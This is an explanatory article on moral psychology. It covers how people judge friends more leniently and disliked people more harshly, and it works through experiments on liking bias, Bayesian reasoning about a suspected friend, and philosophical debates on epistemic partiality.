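# Bias in moral intuition: favouring people we like, assuming the worst of people we dislike, and how to correct it

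## Moral intuitions and how a bias in them is shown

People often judge the same act differently depending on who did it. Suppose someone presents a plan to the board and leaves out the name of the colleague who wrote half of it. If the presenter is a friend, we blame nerves and late slides and expect the name to be added next time, but if it is someone we dislike, we see theft, even though the harm to the co-author is the same.

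Psychologists have measured gaps of this kind for decades. Some are biases, meaning consistent shifts in judgement caused by something that should not count. Others are justified, since we may know things about a friend that we do not know about the colleague. To tell the two apart, it helps to know how people reach such verdicts, what exactly they are judging, and how an experimenter separates the effect of who acted from the effect of what they did.

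### Quick verdicts

A moral intuition is a quick verdict that an act or person is good or bad. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) defined it as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking, while the person is unaware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. In moral reasoning, the person deliberately and consciously works through information about people to reach a judgement.

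In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) reviewed evidence on how quickly people judge right and wrong. Electrical recordings show that the brain responds differently to bad and good events within 300 to 600 milliseconds. In one experiment, people read words for actions and decided whether each action was morally wrong. Almost 80% of them could answer in under half a second on average, but at that speed they judged 32% of the neutral actions to be wrong and 30% of the wrong actions not to be. When the experimenters allowed 800 milliseconds, these error rates fell to 10% and 12%.

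Malle argues that a verdict this fast may reflect who caused an event and whether they meant to, but not what reasons they had or whether they could have prevented the harm, which take further thought to work out.

### Wrongness, blame, punishment and character

Participants answer different questions in different studies of moral judgement, and a bias in the answers to one question may not appear in the answers to another.

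| What people judge | A typical question | What mainly moves the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | How wrong was it to leave the name out? | What the person intended and believed |
| Blame | How much blame does the person deserve for what happened? | Intentions, the harm done, and whether the person could have prevented it |
| Punishment | What penalty should follow? | Blame, and the severity of the harm |
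| Moral character | How honest, fair or trustworthy is this person? | Motives, as a guide to future conduct |

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review the evidence for distinguishing judgements of wrongness, blame and character from one another and from punishment. In experiments that Fiery Cushman published in 2008, how wrong people judged an act to be depended mostly on how far the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm followed. Blame and punishment depended much more on the damage. Judgements of character can differ from all of these. People think worse of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with their own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, though they consider neither request wrong. Punishment goes beyond judging someone to making them worse off, so Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, list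 moral sanctions separately from moral judgements.

Different kinds of moral judgment are not always clearly separate. Malle cites a study in which participants gave nearly the same ratings for "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy", perhaps because people given several similar scales treat them as one.

Whether people show favouritism can depend on which moral question they are asked. In a 2012 experiment that Malle describes, Linke asked people about a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how *bad* the theft was depended on how close the thief was to the participant, but ratings of how morally *wrong* it was did not. Malle suggests that people use "wrong" to classify a type of act, while their use of "bad" also reflects their feelings about the person. But Kupfer and colleagues cite other studies in which people did rate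 a misdeed as less wrong when a friend or relative had committed it, so Linke's result doesn't show that judgements of wrongness are free of favouritism. Still, someone who checks their own fairness by asking only "was it wrong?" could miss a bias in how bad they feel it was.

### Does reasoning follow the verdict or make it?

Haidt's 2001 paper is the best-known argument for doubting that reflection will correct a quick verdict that favours a friend. It opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They then mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, mention emotional damage, remember there was none, and often end by saying they cannot explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt and his co-workers called this moral dumbfounding.

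In Haidt's social intuitionist model, an event triggers an intuition, and the intuition produces the judgement. The person looks for arguments only afterwards, and mainly when somebody asks, like a lawyer defending a client. Those arguments may sway a listener, chiefly by triggering new intuitions in them. Simply knowing that one's friends have condemned somebody also has an effect, even without an argument. Haidt gives the example of a friend who tells you how Robert mistreated her. You will probably side with her, and you will think hard about Robert's possible reasons only if something makes it hard to side with her, for instance if Robert is your friend too.

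Haidt allowed that people reflecting privately can sometimes use logic to argue themselves out of an intuition, or gain a competing one by imagining another person's position, but he thought both were rare. He offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, and he meant it to describe how people judge without suggesting that they ought to judge that way.

Haidt's model is one of several dual-process accounts, which divide thinking into a fast, effortless, automatic kind and a slow, effortful, conscious kind. Joshua Greene's version has attracted the most experiments in moral psychology. Greene proposed that fast thinking tends to produce verdicts about rights and duties, while slow thinking tends to produce verdicts that weigh costs against benefits. The usual test cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people approve of flipping a switch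 to divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead, but most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene argues that the thought of pushing him sets off a strong automatic reaction that slow thinking seldom overrides.

If Greene is right that slow thought leads to cost-benefit verdicts, making people think harder should make them more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants in which experimenters had either encouraged slow thinking (by instructions to reflect, or an enforced wait) or hampered it (by time limits, memory tasks or fatigue). Verdicts moved in the direction Greene predicts by 0.06 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average), which is close to zero and was not statistically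 significant. Correcting for small studies that were probably never published lowered the estimate to −0.02. The estimate was higher, at 0.11, in studies that had confirmed that their manipulation worked. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports experiments in which people with a heavy mental load became *more* willing to make the sacrifice when it required action, the reverse of what Greene would expect. This type of experiment therefore gives little support to Greene's pairing of slow thought with cost-benefit verdicts, but the broader idea that people have quick moral reactions does not depend on that pairing.

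The main objection to Haidt is that reasoning changes moral verdicts more often than he allows. Malle reports that in later replications, only 32% of the participants who condemned a scenario gave even one dumbfounded answer, even though the interviewer had to undermine every reason they offered. Many participants also did not believe that the supposedly harmless acts were harmless, so they had a reason to condemn them. Malle adds that people readily revise blame when they learn something new. For example, a father who hurts his daughter looks cruel until one learns that he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. People take about two and a half seconds to revise their judgment and show no discernible pull towards their first answer.

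Experiments also provide evidence that reflection matters even when people learn no new facts. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some participants to think about the reasons for their answers to moral dilemmas and others to go with their intuitions. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons brought answers closer to moral norms. The time people spent did not explain this, and dwelling on their intuitions did not have the same effect. Rehren's pooled result may show so little effect because many of those studies changed how long or how hard people could think without directing what they thought about.

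On balance, Haidt seems right that the verdict often comes before the reasoning, but too pessimistic about how much reasoning can change it afterwards. Reasoning that can change a verdict won't necessarily correct a bias, though, because a person can look for reasons that favour a friend and find them.

### Holding the act constant

Bias is hard to detect in everyday life because friends and disliked colleagues seldom do exactly the same thing. The standard experiment therefore holds the act constant. In the example of the missing name, a researcher would write one account of the board meeting and make two copies that differ only in who gave the presentation. The researcher would toss a coin to decide which copy each participant reads, ask everyone the same question on the same scale, and compare the average answers of the two groups.

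A coin toss decides which copy each participant reads. If participants chose their own, lenient people might pick the friend's version more often, and the averages would differ because the readers differed. Random assignment spreads lenient and severe people over both groups, more evenly as the groups grow. Each participant reads only one copy, because anyone who reads both can guess the purpose and even out their answers.

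In Mark Alicke's classic 1992 study, participants read about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary gift, others that he wanted to hide cocaine. The accident was the same, but as Kupfer and colleagues recount, people judged the man with the cocaine to be more reckless and selfish. Malle argues that such designs are difficult to interpret because information about someone's character also invites guesses about other things, such as what the person was thinking or how careful they usually are, so readers may imagine the act differently even when its description is the same.

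A cleaner approach is to change how much people like someone without telling them anything about that person's morals. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022) did this in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, using recordings of an actress that participants believed were a live video call. Participants made faces to express emotions, and the actress either copied each expression or kept her face still. Some participants then read a bland work assessment of her with no moral content, and rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy, fair, just, considerate and reliable she was.

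In that condition the average rating was 5.04 when she had copied their expressions and 3.98 when she had not. Is a gap of 1.06 points large? That depends on how much ratings vary anyway. If everyone in a group gives nearly the same score, one point is enormous, and if scores run all the way from 1 to 7 it is modest. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the spread of scores within the groups, and the result is the effect size *d*:

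*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviations here were 1.10 and 1.01. For two groups of similar size, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared figures, which is 1.06. The difference between the group means was also 1.06, so *d* = 1.06 ÷ 1.06, or 1.0. (Bocian and colleagues report 1.04, a trivial difference.) If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.0 means the average rating in the copied group is higher than about 84% of the ratings in the other group. For a *d* of 0.5 the figure is 69%, and for 0.2 it is 58%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

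Because *d* has no units, it can be used to compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used years in prison. However, *d* describes groups, and nobody in the video experiment rated the same woman under both conditions, so it cannot be used to identify which participants let their liking sway them.

### A lenient judge and an erratic one

Judgements can go wrong through noise as well as bias. For example, two judges might hear the same series of petty thefts, each of which deserves a fine of 100. Anna is biased, because she always fines strangers 100 and friends 60. Ben fines anything from 60 to 140, whoever the defendant is, depending on his mood, the time of day and what he heard last. His judgements are noisy, meaning that they vary in a way that favours nobody in particular but still produces errors. His fines average 100, but a thief he fines 140 still pays too much.

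Moral judgments are noisy. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six life-and-death dilemmas, then judge them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. Few of these changes seemed considered. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their view accounted for only about a sixth of the changes, and those who had changed their ratings once were more likely to do so again in a third round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the changes may come from carelessness with an online questionnaire rather than real wavering about right and wrong.

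Noise makes bias harder to see. If someone condemns a disliked colleague on Monday and excuses a friend on Friday, that one pair of verdicts cannot show whether they are biased like Anna or were just having a bad day on Monday. Across hundreds of randomly assigned people, the scatter largely cancels out of the two averages, so experimenters can detect a shift that no single participant could find in themselves. But the scatter still widens the spread that the gap is divided by to get *d*, so the same favouritism gives a smaller *d* among erratic judges than among steady ones.

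### Whether the difference should count

If the sample is large, the assignment random and the gap between the averages clear, the experimenter has established that the offender's identity changed the verdict. Whether it *should* have is a moral question that adding participants won't settle. The cocaine in Alicke's study plainly has some bearing on the driver's character, though not on how badly the other motorist was hurt. Even the relevance of the still face in the video experiment is debatable, because a participant might take it as slight evidence that the woman was inconsiderate, and "considerate" was one of the traits on the list.

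A gap between two averages also doesn't show which one is biased. People may have been too soft on the friend, too hard on the disliked colleague, or both, and these possibilities can't be told apart without a neutral stranger for comparison. Not everyone agrees, either, that people should treat friends and strangers equally. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people thought it morally right for others to be more lenient towards their own friends and kin. Anyone who holds that view could see the same gap as loyalty rather than bias.

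## When judging a friend differently is an error

People who defend leniency towards a friend as loyalty and people who condemn it as bias are often answering different questions. "Should I judge my friend differently?" can be a question about what my friend probably did, how bad it was, or what I owe them now. Knowing someone well is often good evidence about what they did. It rarely makes the act any better or worse, but it can matter a great deal for what to do next. Many errors come from letting the answer to one question distort the answer to another, as when wanting to stand by a friend makes us think it less likely that they did it.

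### What probably happened

Suppose money is missing from a club's cash box, and one of the five people with keys must have taken it. A witness saw one of the five leave the office alone shortly before the treasurer found the box empty. How likely is it that this person took the money?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, needs two numbers. The *prior* is the probability that the person took the money, leaving the sighting aside. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the sighting is if the person took the money than if they did not. Say a witness would see a thief leave the office 80% of the time, and would see an innocent keyholder leave it 20% of the time. The ratio is then 4. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

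odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

If you know only that someone is one of five keyholders, a prior of 20% is reasonable, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. If the person is a friend with a good record, your prior might be 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%.

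So the same sighting should leave you at 50% for the stranger and 17% for the friend, provided the record supports the priors. If your friend has counted the takings every week for six years and the books have always balanced, a low prior is justified. Six years of enjoyable dinners are much weaker evidence, because the friend had no chance to steal at them. If the dinners are all you have to go on, your prior should be close to the 20% you would use for anyone else with a key. If you start at 5% because you like the person, you can do the arithmetic correctly and still end at 17% when you should be near 50%.

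You can also start from a sound prior but then understate the strength of the evidence. If you don't want the sighting to mean much, you might treat it as only 1.5 times as likely if your friend is guilty as if they are innocent. Their probability of guilt then rises from 5% to only 7%. This counts their good record twice, because the record has already lowered the prior. The error grows as more evidence comes in. The last column of the table shows the case where you find two more pieces of evidence, each as strong as the sighting and all independent of one another.

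| Who is under suspicion | Prior | Likelihood ratio used | After one piece of evidence | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 20% | 4 | 50% | 94% |
| Friend with a good record | 5% | 4 | 17% | 77% |
| The same friend, evidence marked down | 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 15% |

If a friend has a good record, it takes more evidence to conclude that they are guilty, but enough evidence will still convince you. If you discount each piece of evidence as it arrives, you may never reach that conclusion.

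A lower ratio is sometimes right. If your friend works in the office and leaves alone most evenings, the sighting tells you little. The same would be true of a stranger with that job, so a good check is to ask whether you would accept that reason for a stranger.

### Explaining the evidence away

In real life we aren't given a likelihood ratio, and we usually respond to bad news about a friend by looking for an explanation. Kim, Park and Young (2020), in *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating*, give the example of someone taking money from a tip jar. You may suppose that a trustworthy friend is making change for a dollar, but you are more likely to think that a stranger is stealing. Psychologists have often treated this difference as motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence or choosing principles to reach the conclusion one wants. Kim and colleagues argue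 that the difference can be perfectly rational.

In their account, a person who meets evidence against a strong belief can do one of three things: revise the belief, add an *auxiliary hypothesis* (an extra claim that reconciles the belief with the evidence, such as the one about making change), or discount the evidence without accounting for it. They consider it rational to revise the belief, or to add a hypothesis if it fits what you saw and the belief it protects was probable to begin with. If the friend puts no note into the jar, the story about change fits badly, and a rational observer drops it and thinks worse of her.

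Kim and colleagues use "rational" narrowly, to describe how someone handles new evidence, whatever the source of their prior. A person whose prior comes entirely from affection or prejudice can update it flawlessly and still be badly wrong. Kim and colleagues' defence therefore supports the update from 5% to 17% but doesn't show that the 5% was justified.

It is also hard to tell from someone's verdict how they reached it. Someone who has honestly considered the innocent explanation and someone who has refused to think about the matter may both go on trusting the friend. Kim and colleagues suggest looking at brain activity. Certain regions become more active when people reason about what others want or believe, so they should be more active in someone working out an explanation than in someone who has stopped thinking.

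The brain studies that Kim and colleagues review gave mixed results. In one, these regions were more active when participants decided whether to punish a cheat from their own group than one from another group. In another, participants judged a harmful act to be less intentional and less blameworthy when the person had earlier played fairly with them, and one of the same regions was less active. Kim and colleagues interpret the first result as a search for innocent explanations and the second as discounting. Both interpretations are plausible but were made after the fact. Kim and colleagues also concede that someone who invents an excuse after reaching a verdict would show the increased activity too, and they propose checking whether it peaks before or after the person answers.

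Their account suggests a check that doesn't need a scanner. Strong beliefs about a friend should make you look for a special explanation when the friend surprises you in either direction, including by being astonishingly generous. If you explain away only the bad surprises, your prior beliefs are probably not the reason. A similar check applies to sources. It is reasonable to dismiss a story from a wildly unreliable newspaper, as long as you would do so whoever the story was about.

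*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) raises a further problem for the rational reading. Strong priors can explain why people doubt good evidence against their beliefs. But Jettinghoff found that people also counted weak information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as "evidence" when it favoured the conclusion they preferred. In the cash box case, this would be like dismissing a bystander who says "I saw her take it" as a gossip while accepting one who says "she would never do that" as a character witness.

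Park and Young (2020) link discounting evidence against a friend to keeping close relationships. That possible benefit may help explain why people do it, but it isn't evidence about who emptied the cash box.

### How bad it was, and what you owe

Suppose it is settled that your friend took 200 from the box, knew it belonged to the club and did not intend to return it. That is just as bad as a stranger doing the same for the same reasons. A sick child or an earlier confession can change the verdict, but it would change it for the stranger too. Friendship can make a theft worse, because a friend who steals from *you* has also betrayed your trust.

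When people seem to disagree about how bad an act was, they often disagree about what happened. "She didn't mean to keep it" is a claim about the friend's intentions, and it needs evidence like any other claim. It helps to settle what the person knew and intended before asking how bad the act was, or we can mistake a generous guess about motive for a judgement of seriousness.

You can be loyal to a friend accused of a crime without changing your estimate of whether they are guilty. You may owe them a visit, a loan for a lawyer, or a chance to explain before you speak to anybody else, and you can do all of this while believing there is a 50% chance they are guilty. You can also refuse to be the person who decides the case.

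Even "giving someone the benefit of the doubt" can be a policy about action. Let the cost of failing to accuse a real thief be 1, and the cost of accusing an innocent person be *k*. If *p* is the probability of guilt, accusing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, which works out as:

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed thief, you should wait until you are 75% sure before accusing anyone. If the accusation would also destroy a friendship, you might count it as nine times as bad and wait until you are 90% sure. You are then slower to accuse your friend, but you still give the witness's account the same weight. A private person can reasonably count the loss of a friendship as a harm, but the club's treasurer acts for all the members and should use the same threshold for everyone.

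### Can friendship ask for a kinder belief?

Some philosophers think this separation of belief from action leaves out part of what friendship is. Simon Keller argued in *Friendship and Belief* (2004) that one can't always be both a good friend and a diligent believer. Sarah Stroud argued similarly in 2006 that friendship makes demands on our beliefs as well as on our feelings and motives. Philosophers call this view *epistemic partiality*. According to Warman's *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2019), this partiality involves looking for evidence that favours our friends, avoiding evidence that doesn't, and needing more evidence before we think badly of them.

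The view is attractive because a friend who helps you without believing you can seem to be missing something. Many people would be hurt if they told a close friend they were innocent of a crime and the friend replied, "I'll pay for your lawyer, but I put it at fifty-fifty." The offer to pay would not make up for the doubt.

The simplest reply is that friends usually have more evidence. They know each other's habits and history, so their evidence may justify a kinder belief. This is why the 5% and 20% priors differ. Extra evidence probably explains a large share of everyday cases, but not the ones that interest Keller and Stroud, where the kinder belief goes beyond what the friend's evidence supports.

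Crawford (2019), in *Believing the best*, rejects the claim on different grounds. Crawford argues that being a good friend partly consists in having attitudes that respond to the qualities one's friend really has. If you admire a friend's honesty, you do so because the friend seems honest. If you believed they were honest *because* they are your friend, your belief would no longer respond to their qualities in that way, so friendship can't supply reasons for it.

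*Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* observes that when you are accused and tell a friend you are innocent, you want more than the comfort of being believed; you want your friend to learn what really happened. That wish isn't met if your friend would have believed you whatever you had done. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* proposes replacing the demand for partial belief with a demand to take our friends seriously, which it argues fits similar cases and what we care about in friendship. On this view, "fifty-fifty" might hurt because your friend estimated the odds before hearing you out.

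Keller (2018) has since given a different defence in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*. He argues that in some perfectly good friendships, each friend is willing to manage their own beliefs for the other's benefit, even if those beliefs become somewhat less accurate. He thinks friendship exists partly to help us cope with not being fully virtuous. His defence seems most convincing where the belief mainly affects the two friends, such as each friend overrating the other's poetry.

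The argument is much less convincing for the cash box, because other people are involved. Suppose the only justified prior for each of the five keyholders is 20%. After the sighting, your friend should be at 50% and the other four at 12.5% each. If liking your friend lowers their prior to 5%, they end up at 17% and the others at nearly 21% each. Because the money is still missing, the suspicion you take off your friend falls on the other four, who did not agree to bear it for the sake of your friendship.

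Keller's 2004 claim that a good friend must sometimes be a poor believer also implies that the good friend's belief is sometimes poorly supported. Even if he is right, the kinder estimate is still an error about what probably happened. He argues that friendship can sometimes make the error worth committing, but a person whose job is to find out who took the money can't accept that error for the sake of friendship.

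### Many people approve of the kinder belief

Psychologists have generally assumed that people want their beliefs to follow the evidence and fail to notice when their beliefs don't. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo tested whether people think others ought to follow the evidence. In one of their stories, Adam learns that the police found cocaine in his childhood friend John's college room. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him. Adam then hears that John has no roommate, has been seen with drug dealers and has been missing classes.

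Participants first estimated how likely a perfectly detached computer would calculate John's innocence to be, based on everything in Adam's mind. They then said how likely Adam *ought* to think it was. The average answers were 39% and 44%. Across all six stories, which included ones about a husband with cancer and a newlywed facing a high divorce rate, the averages were 31% and 41%. Of the 839 participants, 53% said the character ought to be more optimistic than the most accurate estimate.

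Many participants did not think they were recommending that anyone defy the evidence. They also marked the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates that the evidence would allow. In John's case, the highest estimate they allowed averaged 58% for the computer and 67% for Adam, so they gave a friend more room to be hopeful with the same facts. Only 9% of those who read about John said that Adam ought to believe something beyond the limit they had set for him. For the newlywed, the figure was 33%.

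Participants may have thought that Adam knew John better than any summary could convey, so Cusimano and Lombrozo ran a second study with 1,021 people in which Adam shared everything he knew with Jasmine, who had grown up with both men but was no longer close to either. Across four such stories, when both characters took the optimistic view, participants rated the belief as more justified when the close friend or relative held it out of moral obligation (5.02 on a seven-point scale) than when the more distant person held it out of preference (4.34). When both characters followed the evidence, participants rated the distant person's belief as more justified (5.30, compared with 5.04 for the close friend or relative).

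Some participants might still have credited the closer person with private knowledge, so in a third study Cusimano and Lombrozo used only the newlywed story and dropped everyone whose accuracy estimates for the husband and his friend differed by more than 10 percentage points. The remaining 142 thought the evidence implied a nearly 60% chance of divorce, yet they rated the husband as more justified in believing the chance was zero (5.24) than in believing it was 70% (4.05). However, a husband's optimism might help save his marriage, while Adam's can't change whose cocaine it was, so the modest five-point shift in John's story is the better guide to how people think about a friend's past conduct.

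People take a similar view of their own beliefs. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked participants about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". When participants thought their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it anyway 17% of the time. Among the fifth of beliefs they considered most morally valuable, this rose to 43%, and they generally felt justified. None of these claims was about a friend, so the percentages don't apply to the cash box. But one of Jettinghoff's findings does seem relevant. Even people who said they disapproved of biased reasoning started treating favourable anecdotes as evidence once they had a moral motive.

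Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people *ought* to reason like this, and their surveys can't settle the question. But if many people approve of it, telling someone they are partial to a friend may not change anything, because they may already know and be proud of it.

### Error by one's own standards

People disagree about whether loyalty should shape belief, so a standard is needed for what counts as an error. In *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, the philosopher Mark Herman (2019) defines a *subjective moral error* as a departure from the morality of the person judging. He argues that scientists should not base their measurements on claims about moral truth, and that a correction will work only if the person being corrected accepts its authority, as people do with their own morality.

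Herman builds up the definition of an error in a short paper, *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*. In the simplest version, an act is an error if it frustrates the person's own moral aims. In one example, Rachael believes in racial equality and has to choose between two job applicants. If she hadn't known their races, she would have hired Shauntel, who is Black. But she does know, goes with her gut and hires Katie, who is white. Rachael has failed by her own standard, so we can see the mistake without an outside theory of justice.

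This simple definition fails when someone has the facts wrong. Justine believes in punishing the guilty and wrongly thinks that Iona is a murderer. Sentencing Iona to death would serve Justine's aim as she sees it, so under this definition it would not be an error, even though Iona is innocent. Herman therefore compares Justine's decision with the aims of an idealised Justine, who knows the relevant facts and would not want Iona dead.

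It is hard to know how far to improve the judge. The idealised Justine could also be calm, more consistent, more compassionate, or impartial like Adam Smith's imagined spectator. Too few improvements would leave her mistakes in place, but too many would make her so different that the real Justine has no reason to accept her values. Herman borrows a solution from the philosopher Connie Rosati, which is to give the idealised judge only those qualities that the real person, thinking under good ordinary conditions, would regard as morally authoritative. He mentions that people differ over loyalty, which some give no moral authority at all.

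So the same lenient judgment of a friend can be an error for one person and not for another. A treasurer who believes that every member deserves equal treatment, but discounts the evidence against a friend, is in Rachael's position. Someone who has thought it over and sincerely believes that friends should think the best of each other may not be making a subjective error, even if their estimate of what happened is wrong.

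The proposal is hard to apply because nobody can consult an idealised version of themselves. Herman leaves open how to measure what that idealised self would want, and suggests only that researchers might adapt methods some doctors use to help patients work out their own values. A person who wants to excuse a friend may also convince themselves that they have always valued loyalty above fairness.

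The standard also gives no grounds to fault someone whose values are bad to begin with. Herman's own example is David, who discriminates by race because he considers racial loyalty a virtue. David's moral view is wrong, but he may be reasoning from it correctly. Similarly, a treasurer who sincerely puts friends first could pass Herman's test while four other keyholders remain under suspicion. Those keyholders have good reason to want a standard that doesn't depend on the treasurer's values.

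## Liking, closeness and good looks

A small favour from a librarian, with no friendship involved, was enough to shift people's moral judgments in a university library in Poland.

### The librarian who waived the fine

Bocian and Wojciszke (2014) studied students who came to the library owing fines for overdue books. The librarian randomly either collected the fine, as the rules required, or waived it. Bocian writes in an article for the website Science Trends that the librarian smiled, said her boss was away, and let the student off because she knew them a bit. The waived fines averaged 15 zloty, a few dollars.

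A few minutes later, a member of the research team stopped the student outside and asked for help with a marketing survey about the university. Most of the questions covered topics such as chairs and internet speed, but students also rated the last person they had dealt with at the library, from 1 to 7, on how honest, fair and proper she was. The librarian averaged 6.22 when she had broken the rules and 5.30 when she had followed them. The standard deviations (0.80 and 1.02) give a *d* of 1.0, which is large, but the estimate is rough because there were only 40 students.

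This is an example of *self-interest bias*, the tendency to judge a wrongdoer more leniently when one benefits from the wrong. Bocian and Wojciszke think it works through liking. Students liked the lenient librarian more than the strict one (6.25 versus 4.65), and in this and two other experiments the extra liking accounted for the whole shift in moral ratings. The researchers tested this with mediation analysis, which checks whether the difference between two groups remains when one compares people who liked the wrongdoer equally. When the experimenters first made participants dislike the rule-breaker, those who profited from the act no longer judged the rule-breaker more leniently.

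Could the students simply have been giving the librarian credit for kindness, which is a moral quality after all? If so, other students who knew the same facts should have given her credit too. Bocian and Wojciszke asked 44 students to read a description of the encounter, imagine that it had happened to them, and fill in the survey as they thought they would have done. Their answers went the other way:

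| Average moral rating of the librarian (1 to 7) | Fine waived | Fine collected |
|---|---|---|
| Students who experienced it | 6.22 | 5.30 |
| Students who imagined it | 5.07 | 6.11 |

The students were not randomly assigned to experience or imagine the encounter, so the two rows may differ partly because the groups were different to begin with. Still, a complete reversal is hard to explain that way. Bocian and Wojciszke suggest that people who imagine a situation judge it by the rules and leave out the feelings they would have had. The students who imagined having the fine waived did not even expect to like the librarian more for it.

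Imagining how you would react is therefore an unreliable way to check your own fairness. If you ask yourself whether you would think well of an official who bent the rules for you, you will probably answer no, and you may well be wrong. The same problem affects many studies of moral judgement, which rely on imagined cases.

Having more mental capacity to spare does not seem to help people avoid self-interest bias when they judge moral character. In *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) report six experiments with 1,680 people that varied how much capacity participants had free. The bias persisted either way.

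### Liking someone for no good reason

The librarian did students a favour, so her case doesn't separate the effect of liking from that of personal gain. In *The mere liking effect*, Bocian, Baryla and colleagues (2018) removed the gain. In four experiments with 645 people, they made strangers more or less likeable in three ways: giving them beliefs that matched or clashed with the participant's, having them copy the participant's facial expressions, or showing their photographs more often. All three affected ratings of the strangers' moral character, and changes in liking, not mood, accounted for the effect. *Liking bias* is rating a person as more moral because one likes them, or less moral because one dislikes them.

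Whether each of these results shows bias depends on what else the participants learned. The beliefs in the first method were about social and economic questions. If you think a decent society looks after its poor, a stranger who agrees with you has given you some evidence of good character, by your standards. Copying someone's expression could also be evidence of good character, since it is a small act of cooperation and people tend to regard cooperation as good.

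Bias from repeated exposure is the hardest to excuse, because seeing a man's photograph more often is no evidence that he is more honest. In one experiment, participants saw photographs of men they did not know, some once and others 5, 10 or 20 times. They liked the men they had seen 10 or 20 times better than those they had seen once or five times, and judged them to be more moral.

At the other extreme, some experiments make a person likeable by describing their virtues. In *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior*, Moreno-Gata, Rodríguez-Torres and colleagues (2024) told British participants about someone called LM, whose "sincerity and honesty shine through", or about an LM who was insincere, unfriendly and incompetent. Participants then read that LM had, for instance, started a false rumour. They judged the act less severe when LM was likeable. But some of them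 also read LM's excuse that someone else had started the rumour and blamed LM. If people who know LM well have just told you that LM is honest, you have a reason to believe the excuse, so LM's good record justifies at least part of the leniency. In a second experiment, LM became likeable by sharing the participant's ideological preferences, which raises the same doubt as the shared beliefs above.

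### Liking against evidence of conduct

The 2022 video-call experiment also tested whether liking still matters when we know something about what a person has done, as we usually do outside the laboratory. An actress either copied participants' expressions or kept her face still, and the gap of 1.06 points appeared among people who had read a bland assessment of her work. Bocian and colleagues gave other participants an assessment that mentioned her conduct. In one version, she always admitted to being late and never altered her job sheet. In another, her supervisor had caught her altering it to hide her lateness. In all, 653 people took part.

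| What the assessment contained | She copied expressions | She kept a still face | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about morals | 5.04 | 3.98 | 1.06 |
| Honest about being late | 5.77 | 5.18 | 0.59 |
| Altered the job sheet | 3.59 | 2.53 | 1.06 |

Bocian and colleagues conclude that information about good or bad conduct reduced the bias, because the *d* they report fell from 1.04 to 0.62 for good conduct and to 0.74 for bad. For good conduct, the gap in points also shrank, perhaps because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise. For bad conduct, participants who knew that the woman had altered her job sheet favoured her for copying their faces by exactly as many points as those who knew nothing against her. The *d* fell only because their ratings of her were more scattered.

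Her conduct nevertheless mattered more than how much they liked her. Altering the job sheet lowered her score by 1.45 points whether or not she had copied their expressions. When she had copied their expressions and altered the sheet, she scored 3.59, lower than the 3.98 she scored when she had kept her face still and there was nothing known against her.

Because copying a face may itself look cooperative, Bocian and colleagues used a more trivial source of liking in two further experiments. Participants answered 17 questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred reality shows or sitcoms. They then saw a supposed employee's answers, which either matched or contradicted theirs on 14 of the questions. In the first of these experiments, 601 British participants read the work assessment before they saw the employee's preferences. Matching preferences raised the employee's character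 rating by 0.28 points, while good rather than bad conduct raised it by 2.09.

In the last experiment, with 398 people, the employee had always altered the job sheet, and only the order of the information varied. Participants who saw the preferences first rated the employee 4.95 if the preferences matched their own and 4.37 if they clashed. The formula used earlier gives a *d* of about 0.75 for this difference, although the published figure is 0.38. The difference disappeared once these participants read about the job sheet. For those who read about the job sheet first, matching preferences made no difference.

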